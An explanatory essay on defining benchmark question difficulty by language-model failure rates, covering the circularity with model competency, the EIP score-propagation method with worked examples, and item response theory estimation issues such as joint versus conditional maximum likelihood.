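# Question difficulty defined by model failure, and the circularity of estimating it together with model competency

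## What does it mean to say that a question is hard for language models?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which evaluators put to language models in order to compare them. The questions may be school mathematics, exam questions in law, programming tasks or puzzles about photographs. Marking the answers gives a table with one row for each model and one column for each question, holding a 1 where the model answered correctly and a 0 where it did not. This table is the response matrix. Some are large and full of holes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes an archive called OpenEval, which holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models, though any one dataset in it covers only between 11 and 252 of them. A tiny invented matrix is enough to show the problem:

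| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |

Leaderboards usually report the last column, where models C and D tie. The average doesn't show that C solved questions 1 and 2, which most of the models solved, while D solved question 1 and question 5, which every other model failed, including the best one. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that accuracy gives a question that nearly every model gets right the same weight as a question that sharply separates the models. Questions of the first kind can make up a large part of a benchmark. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all fifteen models answered 95 of the closed questions correctly,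 31.1% of the total, so those questions raised every score equally and didn't help distinguish the models.

The average also depends on the mix of questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two models that do about equally well on easy questions but very differently on hard ones. The models nearly tie on a benchmark with mostly easy questions, but one clearly wins when most of the questions are hard. To correct for this, an evaluator needs to know which questions are hard.

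### Hard in itself, hard for people, hard for models

Calling a question hard can be a claim about the question itself. Computer scientists, for example, measure a problem's complexity by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, regardless of who is solving it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) aims for the same independence with written rubrics that set levels of demand on 19 dimensions without reference to how any population performs.

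The speaker may also mean that people find the question hard. E2H-AMC, a set of about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, has difficulty scores derived from the results of the secondary-school students who took the tests. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used it in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* to compare human and model difficulty on the same questions.

The remaining sense is difficulty for a given pool of models, an approach long used in testing people. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) points out that testers generally calculate a question's difficulty from earlier results on the same population, without any theory of what makes the problem hard. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) calls this kind of difficulty "populational" because changing the population, even by improving a single member, changes the difficulty scores. This matters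 little for people, since a large human population stays much the same from year to year. But *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that AI systems are few and constantly changing, so difficulty scores based on their results may change too often to be useful.

The three senses can differ widely. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five models twelve classic algorithmic problems and counted the tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one after another) in their answers. Sorting a list is easy in complexity theory. Subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target, is NP-hard, and nobody expects a fast general method for such problems. Yet one of the models needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum. Wu and colleagues say this is probably because a sorted list is a long answer and the model can make a mistake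 at every step. Across the twelve problems, the rank correlation between theoretical complexity and output length was between 0.008 and 0.213, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. We should expect some mismatch, because worst-case complexity describes the worst inputs as they grow without limit, and these models received generated lists of at most 100 numbers.

Difficulty for people and difficulty for models can even be negatively correlated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks from Google, compared the accuracy of people and 18 models across 19 kinds of task and found a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. The collection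 is unusual because its questions were chosen to trip models up, and the people and the models answered overlapping but different sets. Still, the result rules out any general assumption that what is hard for models is hard for people.

### Measuring difficulty by failure

Most difficulty scores in model evaluation are based on model failure. The simplest is the probability that a single model gets the question wrong. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore define a model's expected success rate on a question as its probability of a correct answer, and estimate it by asking the question repeatedly, 50 times for small models and 5 times for a larger, more expensive one. The chance of failing is one minus that rate. If one correct answer in several attempts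 counts as success, the chance of failing is lower. A model that gets a question right half the time on independent attempts has a 50% chance of failing on one try, but only about a 3% chance of failing on all of five. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) counts a failure only if a separate agent has first validated the question, so that defective questions are not mistaken for hard ones.

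A single model's failures are a poor guide to how other models will fare. Its errors are likely to mix the difficulty of the question with the weaknesses and biases of that particular model, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) objects. The usual remedy is to ask many models and take the share that fail. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, take this failure rate as their measure of difficulty. In symbols, it comes to

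$$D_M(p) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{m \in M} Y(m,p)}{|M|}$$

Here $M$ is the model pool, $|M|$ is the number of models, and $p$ is a problem. The response matrix entry $Y(m,p)$ is 1 if model $m$ answered problem $p$ correctly and 0 if it did not. The fraction is the share of models that succeed, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share that fail. If six models out of eight fail, the difficulty is 0.75.

Bao and colleagues stress that the measure depends on the pool of models, $M$, and "should not be interpreted as intrinsic or human difficulty". They split their own pool of eight models into two groups of four and ranked the same problems by each group's failures. The two rankings correlated at 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only at 0.519 on HARP, another set of competition problems. The full pool's failure rate correlated with difficulty labels derived from people at 0.535 on E2H-AMC and 0.354 on HARP. So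 on competition mathematics, unlike on the tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, questions that are hard for people also tend to be hard for models, though the relationship is loose.

The failure rate also doesn't depend on which models failed. In the invented matrix, three of the four models failed question 4 and three failed question 5, so both have a difficulty of 0.75. But the strongest model solved question 4 and failed question 5. Sun and colleagues argue that this should count, because a failure by a capable model is better evidence of difficulty than a failure by a weak one. A crude way to include it is to add up the accuracies of the models that failed. Question 4 then gets 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.4, and question 5 gets 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more refined calculation of this kind, called Empirical Interaction Propagation, in which a question's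 difficulty increases with the competency of the models that fail it.

### The Rasch formula

Item response theory comes from educational testing, and works from an explicit formula for the chance of a correct answer. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for tests of people:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\text{competency} - \text{difficulty}))}$$

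The predicted chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the model's competency and the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if competency is one unit higher than difficulty and 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Adding ten to every competency and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the zero point is a convention. Neither number is observed directly, so the basic method estimates both by finding the competencies and difficulties that make the recorded response matrix most probable.

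If every model has answered every question, the plain Rasch model gives the same difficulty to any two questions with the same number of failures, regardless of which models failed, so questions 4 and 5 tie again. Sun and colleagues reject the failure rate because it ignores competency, but the Rasch model they fit instead ranks the questions in exactly the same order when the data are complete. Competency affects the ranking when the language models have answered different sets of questions, or when the formula has more terms.

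The most common extra term is discrimination, which multiplies the gap between competency and difficulty. It lets the chance of success rise steeply with competency on one question and barely at all on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The index estimates difficulty for whole benchmarks rather than single questions. Two of these benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty, but a model has to gain about 35 points on the index to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 points to do so on ARC-AGI.

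*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that a more competent model has a higher predicted chance of success on every question, as long as discrimination stays above zero. Question 5 in the invented matrix, which the crude weighting above made the hardest of the five, does not fit that pattern, because only D, a model from the bottom of the table, solved it. An analyst who allowed negative discrimination values would probably give the question one, and would then not count D's success as a sign of competency.

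### The circle

A question is hard for language models when strong models fail it, but a strong model is one that solves hard questions, so each definition depends on the other. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models count as more capable if they score well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models cannot score highly on them. The index estimates both from the models' benchmark scores alone. Zhang and colleagues likewise call their difficulty and competency scores "mutually dependent".

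The invented matrix shows how question difficulty and model scores depend on each other. Adding up the accuracies of the models that failed each question gives difficulties of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8 for questions 1 to 5. If each model's score is the total difficulty of the questions it solved, A gets 2.6, D gets 1.8, B gets 1.2 and C gets 0.4. D's correct answer to question 5 has lifted it from joint last to second place. But those difficulties came from the old accuracies, in which D was a weak model. When they are recalculated from the new scores, question 2, which only D failed, rises from 9% of the total difficulty to 16% because D now counts as a strong model. That changes the models' scores again, and so on. Repeating the calculation may lead to stable numbers, as Zhang and colleagues prove it does for their method. The numbers would be the same if D had guessed right on question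 5, or if the answer key were wrong there.

### What evaluators use the scores for

Weighted leaderboards are the most direct use of these difficulty estimates. When Zhang and colleagues ranked 30 models on 35,550 questions, the very small model Qwen2-0.5B ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, even though it answered only 20.2% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite answered 30.49%. Qwen2-0.5B had solved 5.5% of the hard questions, compared with 2.4% for DeepSeek-Chat-Lite. This may be a real strength that accuracy hides, but both shares are tiny and several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses could account for some of the gap. Epoch AI calculates all the values in its index together, so it warns that new models or results may slightly shift the values even of models whose own data have not changed.

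Difficulty scores also help evaluators build short tests. Running a full benchmark is expensive, and many of its questions are redundant. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, reports that on some widely used benchmarks fewer than 20% of the questions can come close to the full result. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates difficulty and discrimination from the answers of earlier models, holds them fixed, and picks questions to suit each new model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used a similar method to estimate scores on three safety benchmarks from about ten questions each. This cost 97% to 99% less than running the benchmarks in full and gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests grew, and at 50 questions random selection estimated the score as well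 or better on five of the eight benchmarks in the study. Ling and colleagues add that the advantage may also shrink when the new models are much stronger than the ones that supplied the difficulty scores, as is usual with a new generation.

Finally, the makers of new benchmarks use model failure to select questions. Kelly and colleagues, for example, kept a candidate question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

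## How does score propagation compute difficulty and competency together?

Recalculating difficulty and competency from each other is only useful if the numbers settle on the same values whatever the first guess was. Empirical Interaction Propagation (EIP) guarantees this. *RankLLM* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method and its proof, and Zhang and colleagues presented it under the name EIP at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

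The idea resembles PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. PageRank counts a page as important if important pages link to it. This definition is circular in the same way, and it also produces a definite score for each page. *RankJudge* (2026), which uses EIP to rank language models that judge conversations, describes the method as a "PageRank-style random walk".

### The two sharing rules

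Score propagation represents the response matrix as a directed bipartite graph, with models on one side, questions on the other, and one arrow for each entry. "Bipartite" means that arrows only connect one side with the other. Scores travel along the arrows, which run from the question to the model if the model solved the question, and from the model to the question if it failed.

Score propagation divides each question's difficulty equally among the models that solved it. If twenty models solved it, each gets a twentieth, and if only one did, that model gets all of it. Each model's competency is divided equally among the questions it failed, so a model that rarely fails adds much more to the difficulty of each question it fails than a model that fails often.

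With the damping factor that Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments, 0.85, the two update equations are

$$\text{difficulty}(q) = 0.85 \sum_{m\ \text{failed}\ q} \frac{\text{competency}(m)}{F(m)} + \frac{0.15}{\text{number of questions}}$$

$$\text{competency}(m) = 0.85 \sum_{q\ \text{solved by}\ m} \frac{\text{difficulty}(q)}{S(q)} + \frac{0.15}{\text{number of models}}$$

$F(m)$ is the number of questions that model $m$ failed, and $S(q)$ is the number of models that solved question $q$. The last term in each equation splits 15% of the total equally, regardless of the answers. The difficulties always add up to 1, and so do the competencies.

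The calculation starts with equal scores for all models and equal scores for all questions. It computes new difficulties from the competencies, then new competencies from those difficulties, and repeats until the scores barely change. Zhang and colleagues then rescale the results so the highest score is 100. The equations also work with partial credit, where the matrix holds fractions between 0 and 1.

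Before propagating scores, the method removes every question that all the models solved or all of them failed. If no model solved a question, there is no model to receive its difficulty score, and the equation would divide by zero. A question that every model solved receives no score from any of them. *RankJudge* also drops such items because they "carry no discriminative signal". In the main study by Zhang and colleagues, only 2% of the questions were of this kind. By convention, the removed questions get the lowest or highest possible difficulty, but they don't affect the ranking of the models.

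The same problem can arise with models. If one model solves every question that any other model solves, it fails only the questions that every model fails. Those have already been removed, so the model has no failures left to divide its competency by. EIP therefore requires even the best model to fail a question that another model solves. This is easy to satisfy with thousands of questions and 30 models of middling accuracy, but harder with a short test and one dominant model.

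### A worked example

Suppose three models answer three questions. Model A solves q1 and q2, B solves q1 and q3, and C solves only q3.

| | q1 | q2 | q3 | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.461 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.302 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.238 |
| Failure rate | 33% | 67% | 33% | |
| EIP difficulty | 0.151 | 0.408 | 0.441 | |

A failed only q3, so it gives all its competency to q3. B failed only q2 and gives all its competency to q2. C failed q1 and q2 and gives half to each. Every model starts with a competency of one third, so in the first round q2 gets 0.85 × (1/3 + 1/6) + 0.05 = 0.475, while q3 gets 0.85 × 1/3 + 0.05 = 0.333. At this point q2 is the hardest question, as it is when ranked by failure rate.

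Next come the competencies. A gets half of q1's difficulty and all of q2's, because no other model solved q2. That brings it to 0.535, well ahead of B at 0.273 and C at 0.192. In the second round A's larger score flows to q3, which overtakes q2:

| Round | q1 | q2 | q3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.192 | 0.475 | 0.333 | 0.535 | 0.273 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.364 | 0.505 | 0.415 | 0.320 | 0.265 |
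| 3 | 0.162 | 0.435 | 0.403 | 0.489 | 0.290 | 0.221 |
| 4 | 0.144 | 0.391 | 0.465 | 0.443 | 0.309 | 0.248 |
| Final | 0.151 | 0.408 | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.302 | 0.238 |

The two questions swap places again in the third round. From the fourth round on, q3 stays in front and the swings die away.

q3 comes out hardest even though only A failed it, because A is the strongest model. Both the failure rate and the Rasch model would rank q2 as hardest. q1 also had only one failure, but it came from C, the weakest model, so q1 ends up with about a third of q3's difficulty. A and B each solved two questions, but A's competency score is well above B's because only A solved q2.

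The order of q2 and q3 in this example depends on the damping factor. Below about 0.63, more of each score comes from the equal handout, and q2 is the hardest question. The damping factor matters much less on a large matrix. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed their full study with a damping factor of 0.5 and with no damping, the two question rankings had a rank correlation of 0.998.

Evaluators can also give hard questions more weight without a loop. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a method that weights each question once, by the inverse of its success rate. In this example, q2 gets twice the weight of q1 or q3, and the models score 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A is still first and C is still last, but the loop changes which question counts as hardest.

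### Why the scores settle

The random walk that *RankJudge* mentions helps explain why there is a single answer. A walker starts at a model, moves to a random question that the model failed, then to a random model that solved that question, and so on. At each step, there is a 15% chance that the walker ignores these results and jumps to any random question from a model, or to any random model from a question. A model's competency is its long-run share of the walker's visits to models.

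The random jumps let the walker get from any model to any other in two steps, so the matrix of two-step probabilities between models has only positive entries. For such a matrix, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that exactly one set of positive competencies, adding up to 1, is left unchanged by the calculation. The difficulties then follow from the competencies.

Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a larger matrix that contains both the models and the questions. In their printed proof, the entries of the vector for random jumps add up to 2 rather than 1, so the matrix isn't quite a matrix of probabilities. Halving the vector fixes this small error without changing the conclusion.

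A more elementary argument also shows how fast the calculation converges. If we run it from two different starting guesses, we can measure the gap between the runs by adding up the differences between their competencies. Sharing scores out can't increase this gap, and damping multiplies it by 0.85 twice per round. The gap therefore shrinks to at most 72% of its size each round, and less than 0.2% of it remains after twenty rounds. On real data, the calculation usually converges faster than this worst case. Zhang and colleagues needed about nine rounds on their full matrix.

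The guarantee covers only the arithmetic, so a response matrix filled in by coin tosses would also lead to one stable set of difficulties and competencies if it passed the checks for division by zero.

### How much a strong model's mistake counts

Zhang and colleagues break down the difficulty of one question in their data, number 14703, which 15 of the 30 models failed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, contributed 32.69% of the difficulty the question received from those 15 models. The next largest contribution was 9.92%, from Yi-1.5-34B, and the smallest was 1.30%, from Llama-3.2-1B.

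GPT-4o's mistake thus counted about 25 times as much as Llama's, because GPT-4o's competency score was nearly six times as high and was divided among far fewer failed questions (7,308, compared with 31,967 for Llama).

Zhang and colleagues present the breakdown as evidence that weak models can't dominate the difficulty scores, and it does support that, since the seven weakest models that failed the question supplied only 18.60% of its difficulty between them. But the equations set no minimum number of failures. By the same figures, a question that only GPT-4o failed would rank as harder than one that only those seven models failed, even though 29 of the 30 models solved the first question. This fits poorly with their conference poster's explanation that a question is hard because enough competent models fail it, not because any single model does.

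Small matrices show the effect at its most extreme. In the earlier invented matrix of four models and five questions, only D solved question 5. EIP removes question 1, since all four models solved it, and then gives these competencies:

| Model | Accuracy | EIP competency |
|---|---|---|
| D | 40% | 0.405 |
| A | 80% | 0.360 |
| B | 60% | 0.155 |
| C | 40% | 0.081 |

D now ranks first, ahead of a model with twice its accuracy. A failed only question 5, so all of A's competency goes to that question, and D receives all of the question's difficulty because no other model solved it. Weighting each question once by the inverse of its solve rate would leave D in second place, so D ranks first because of the loop. If D had also failed question 5, EIP could not have produced a ranking, because A would have had no failures left.

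With tens of thousands of questions, no single answer can do this, because GPT-4o's competency is spread over the thousands of questions it fails. A model can still gain by solving many questions that strong models fail, whether by skill or by luck.

### Thirty models and 35,550 questions

The main study covers six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, supplied 12,032 questions, and HellaSwag, in which models pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, supplied 10,042. Together they make up 62% of the questions. The rest came from BBH (varied reasoning tasks), MATH, GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The 30 models all date from 2024 and range from half a billion to several hundred billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues set the models to choose their most likely words instead of sampling at random, so that the results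 would be reproducible.

The resulting ranking is close to a ranking by accuracy. The Kendall correlation between the two (the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders) is 0.849 in the main text and 0.876 in the appendix. With either value, EIP reversed about 30 of the 435 pairs. No model moved more than four places, and six did not move.

The rankings changed most near the bottom, where the ten least accurate models shifted by 2.4 places on average, compared with one place for the ten most accurate. Zhang and colleagues say EIP's emphasis on hard questions makes the most difference there. Guessing may be part of the reason. Someone who guesses on a multiple-choice test does about as well on the hard questions as on the easy ones, so a method that rewards hard questions relatively favors guessers. The results for the Llama family fit this.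 Llama-3.1-8B answered 51.2% of all questions correctly, and hard questions made up 11.1% of its correct answers. The 1B version answered only 10.2% correctly, but hard questions made up 15.6% of its correct answers. Zhang and colleagues interpret the similar profiles as a trait that the family keeps as its models grow, but the data can't separate that explanation from guessing.

At the top, DeepSeek-V3 scored 100, Gemini-1.5-Pro 92.8 and GPT-4o 88.3, although GPT-4o was more accurate than Gemini-1.5-Pro. The stated reason is that Gemini did better on harder questions, but the figures conflict. Gemini answered 5% more of the medium and hard questions according to the main text, while in the appendix its accuracy was 0.6% higher on hard questions but it answered 2.9% fewer medium ones. If the appendix is right, a 0.6% lead on hard questions was enough to reverse the order of the two models.

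The ranking of models is fairly stable when the questions change. Its rank correlation with the full ranking is 0.960 when HellaSwag is removed and 0.997 when GPQA is removed. With a sample of 180 questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, the correlation is 0.89, and with 1,780 questions it is 0.97. The scores were also fairly stable in experiments that changed the model pool.

EIP takes 0.054 seconds to converge on an ordinary processor. Zhang and colleagues report 0.006 seconds, but that is the time for one of the nine rounds. On the same processor, fitting the Rasch model took about half an hour, and fitting the 2PL model, which adds discrimination, took over an hour. On a recent graphics processor, the 2PL fit took 0.59 seconds. EIP's speed advantage will rarely decide which method an evaluator should use, because the 30 models first had to write more than a million answers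 to fill in the response matrix.

### Do people agree with the difficulty scores?

To compare the scores with human opinion, Zhang and colleagues showed 20 evaluators 70 pairs of questions, each pair from the same subject, and asked which question was harder. The evaluators were two of the paper's authors and 18 students, mostly undergraduates. They saw neither the models' results nor each other's choices, and could skip questions outside their knowledge. The researchers then checked how often each method's result matched the majority's choice.

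| Method | Agreement with the majority | Pairs out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| EIP | 90.0% | 63 |
| Failure counts | 62.9% | 44 |
| IRT with three competencies per model | 52.9% | 37 |
| 2PL | 51.4% | 36 |
| Rasch model (1PL) | 50.0% | 35 |

EIP's lead of 19 pairs over failure counts is too large to attribute to chance. It is the paper's best evidence that considering which models failed, not just how many, brings the scores closer to what people mean by difficulty.

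Agreement with individual evaluators was much lower. For the ten whose results appear in the paper, EIP matched an average of 63% of their choices (ranging from 37.1% to 74.3%), compared with 52% for failure counts. EIP did better than failure counts for 18 of the 20 evaluators, by an average margin of 9.3 percentage points.

The two sets of figures are compatible, because a majority vote cancels out much of the noise in individual opinions. If 20 people each agreed with a score on 63% of pairs, independently of one another, their majority would agree with it on roughly 85%. The individual figures may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues say they excluded skipped pairs, but every printed figure is a multiple of 1/70, so either these ten people skipped nothing or their skipped pairs counted as disagreements. The 90% therefore measures how well EIP matches the pooled impression of a group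 of students, and is weak evidence that any one person would agree with it. That impression is of how hard the questions looked, since nobody measured how many of the evaluators could solve them.

Failure counts agreed with the majority on 44 pairs, but the Rasch model agreed on only 35, no better than chance. This is puzzling because the response matrix is complete, so both methods should rank the questions in the same order. *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) explains that the number of correct answers to a question is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that it contains all the information the data hold about that question's difficulty. In the best-fitting solution, each question's difficulty makes the expected number of solvers equal to the actual number. Because the same models attempt every question, fewer solvers always means a higher difficulty.

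Zhang and colleagues fitted the Rasch model with a mild penalty on large values, which should not change the order. There are three other possible causes:

- Ties. Once the method has removed the questions that all or none of the 30 models solved, only 29 different failure counts are possible, so many questions share one. Tiny rounding errors in the Rasch fit could then decide which of two tied questions ranks higher. For ties alone to explain the gap, at least nine of the 70 pairs would have to be tied.
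- Bounds. The fit kept all difficulties between −5 and 5, so very easy or very hard questions could pile up at the limits and become indistinguishable.
- Incomplete fitting. The program stopped after at most 1,000 steps, and it had more than 35,000 numbers to adjust.

In the paper's small simulation with 100 questions, the Rasch fit correctly gave equal competencies to models with equal accuracy. This makes a basic programming error less likely and suggests that the problem arose at full scale. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing. This matrix clearly does, with over a thousand questions per model, whereas an ordinary exam has far more test-takers than questions.

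Whatever the cause, the 50% is weak evidence about the Rasch model itself. The 62.9% for failure counts better indicates how a complete fit would have performed. Ties may also have inflated EIP's lead over failure counts, since two questions rarely get exactly the same EIP score. EIP and failure counts must have disagreed on at least 19 of the 70 pairs, which suggests that many pairs had similar or equal failure counts. A fairer comparison would report the tied pairs separately.

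### The five-model simulation

No one knows the true competencies of real models, so Zhang and colleagues also invented five models whose correct ranking they specified in advance. The models answered 70 easy, 21 medium and 9 hard questions:

| Model | Easy solved | Medium solved | Hard solved | Accuracy | EIP score | "True" rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 100.0 | 1 |
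| M2 | 70 | 11 | 4 | 85% | 95.5 | 2 |
| M4 | 46 | 15 | 0 | 61% | 59.9 | 3 |
| M5 | 47 | 14 | 0 | 61% | 58.2 | 4 |
| M3 | 47 | 13 | 0 | 60% | 56.9 | 5 |

Only EIP reproduced the "true" ranking in full. Accuracy and the Rasch model both tied M1 with M2, and M4 with M5. The 2PL model put M4 last. The version with three competencies per model put M4 first and M2 last, although M2 solved 24 more questions than M4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that 100 questions may be too few to estimate three competencies for each model.

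The simulation's "true" ranking assumes that a hard question should count for more than a medium one, but this is the very assumption that separates EIP from accuracy and the Rasch model. M1 and M2 both solved 85 questions, with M1 solving one more hard question and one fewer medium question. Zhang and colleagues state that M1 "solves more hard questions and should rank higher", and so they treat the other methods' different rankings as errors.

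Any scoring that weights hard questions above medium ones, and medium above easy, would also pass the simulation. Across the five models, the solve rates were 80% for easy questions, 60% for medium and 20% for hard. Weighting each class once by the inverse of its solve rate produces the same order, M1, M2, M4, M5, M3, without a loop between difficulty and competency. The simulation therefore doesn't test that loop, which is the new part of EIP.

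A more informative simulation would fix each model's competency first, generate its answers at random from a stated formula, and check which method recovers the competencies. The outcome would depend on the formula: if the answers followed the Rasch model, for example, M1's extra success on a hard question and its extra failure on a medium one would cancel out exactly, and M1 and M2 should tie.

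## Does item response theory remove the circularity?

Under the Rasch model, an evaluator can work out how much more competent one language model is than another without estimating question difficulty. Score propagation can't do this because it always calculates difficulty and competency from each other, even though the scores converge. But the Rasch comparison only holds if the language models' answers follow the Rasch formula, and many IRT studies of language models use estimation methods or more flexible formulas that don't allow a comparison without difficulty estimates.

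### Choosing the zero and the unit

The zero point of the Rasch scale is arbitrary, so the analyst has to choose one, often by making the difficulties add up to zero. In the 2PL model the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all competencies and difficulties and halving all discriminations leaves every prediction unchanged.

Takayama and Shimizu set the zero point and unit of the competency scale by giving a reference group of language models an average competency of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They did this separately for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions, so a competency of 1 in psychology can't be compared with a competency of 1 in algebra.

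If the analyst allows negative discrimination, the response matrix doesn't determine the direction of the scale. Reversing the sign of every competency, difficulty and discrimination changes no prediction, so the matrix fits equally well with the models ranked in the opposite order. Analysts usually rule this out by requiring discrimination to be positive, which means they assume from the start that more competent models are more likely to answer each question correctly.

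None of this affects comparisons between models as long as enough questions connect them. Suppose half of the models answered one set of questions and the other half a completely different set. The analyst could then raise all the competencies and difficulties in only one half, so comparisons between the halves would be meaningless. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, notes that enough overlap between the sets puts all the estimates on the same scale.

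### Comparing two models without the difficulties

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions and both follow the Rasch model. On every question, A's odds of a correct answer are three times B's. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Their chances of success vary with the difficulty of the question:

| Question | A correct | B correct | Only A correct | Only B correct |
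|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 75% | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| Medium | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Hard | 10% | 3.6% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

In every row, A is three times as likely as B to be the only one to succeed. The algebra shows why. Write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the two competencies and $b$ for the difficulty of the question. If the two models answer independently, then

$$\frac{P(\text{only A correct})}{P(\text{only B correct})} = \frac{e^{\theta_A - b}}{e^{\theta_B - b}} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$$

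The shared denominator and the difficulty both cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. When exactly one of the models solves a question, the chance that it was A depends only on the gap in their competency.

If model A alone solves 300 questions and model B alone solves 100, the ratio is 3 and the estimated competency gap is ln 3, or 1.10. The standard error is about 0.12, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.87 to 1.32. The estimate uses only the 400 questions that exactly one model solved, and it doesn't require knowing whether those questions were hard.

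Statisticians call this conditional maximum likelihood, because it only uses probabilities that are conditional on how many models solved a question. The method also works for larger pools of models. Each model has a weight of $e^{\theta}$. If three models have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and exactly one of them solved a question, the chance that it was the strongest is 3/5. If exactly two solved it, the chance that the strongest was one of them is 6/7. Difficulty affects how many models solve a question, but once that number is fixed, these chances don't depend on difficulty. The analyst can therefore find the competencies that best explain which models succeeded.

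The same calculation works with the roles reversed. *Two-Item Testing* shows that the difference in difficulty between two questions can be calculated from how many people got only the first right and how many got only the second right, however ability is spread among them.

Georg Rasch called this property "specific objectivity" and explained the term in a 1977 memo, *On Specific Objectivity*. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* quotes his definition, which requires that the comparison of two objects be "independent of the choice of the agent" and of the other objects in the collection. In a benchmark, the language models are the objects and the questions are the agents. The gap between A and B should therefore be the same, apart from chance, for any selection of the questions and any other models in the pool. "Specific" means that this holds only within a stated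 frame of reference, here the set of models and questions that follow the formula.

Which terms cancel depends on how the analyst defines difficulty. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) gives each language model a separate competency for each language it is questioned in. When a model answers the same question in two languages, the difficulty cancels and only the difference between its two competencies remains. This assumes that translation doesn't change the difficulty. If a clumsy translation made a question harder for every model, the added difficulty would appear as lower competency in that language.

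### Why joint estimation doubles the gap

Joint maximum likelihood, the basic method of estimating competencies and difficulties together, puts the gap between models A and B at 2.20, twice the conditional estimate.

Questions that both models solved get a difficulty of minus infinity, and those that both failed get plus infinity. These questions fit perfectly whatever the competencies are, so they don't affect the estimated gap. If only one model solved a question, the best-fitting difficulty makes the expected number of solvers equal to one, which places the question halfway between the two competencies. A solved 300 of the 400 questions that only one model solved, so its fitted chance of success on each is 75%, which puts its competency ln 3 above the midpoint. B's competency is ln 3 below the midpoint by the same reasoning, so the gap is 2 × ln 3 = 2.20.

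The error is treating all 400 questions as medium difficulty. If A had a 75% chance and B a 25% chance of solving such questions, both models would solve about 19% of them and both would fail another 19%. None of the 400 had either outcome, because joint estimation assigned medium difficulty to the questions that exactly one model solved. The same two answers determine a question's difficulty and then count as evidence about the models.

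*On the Relationships Between Sum Score Based Estimation and Joint Maximum Likelihood* (Del Pino, San Martín and colleagues) gives a similar explanation of the bias for tests of people. Joint estimation gives the same result as a model in which everyone with the same total score has the same ability, which ignores the effect of chance on the score.

More questions don't help, because each one adds another unknown difficulty and only two answers from which to estimate it. If A alone solved 3,000 and B alone solved 1,000, the joint estimate would still be 2.20. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this problem in 1948 for a different kind of statistical model. It is now called the incidental parameters problem, after the unknowns whose number grows with the data.

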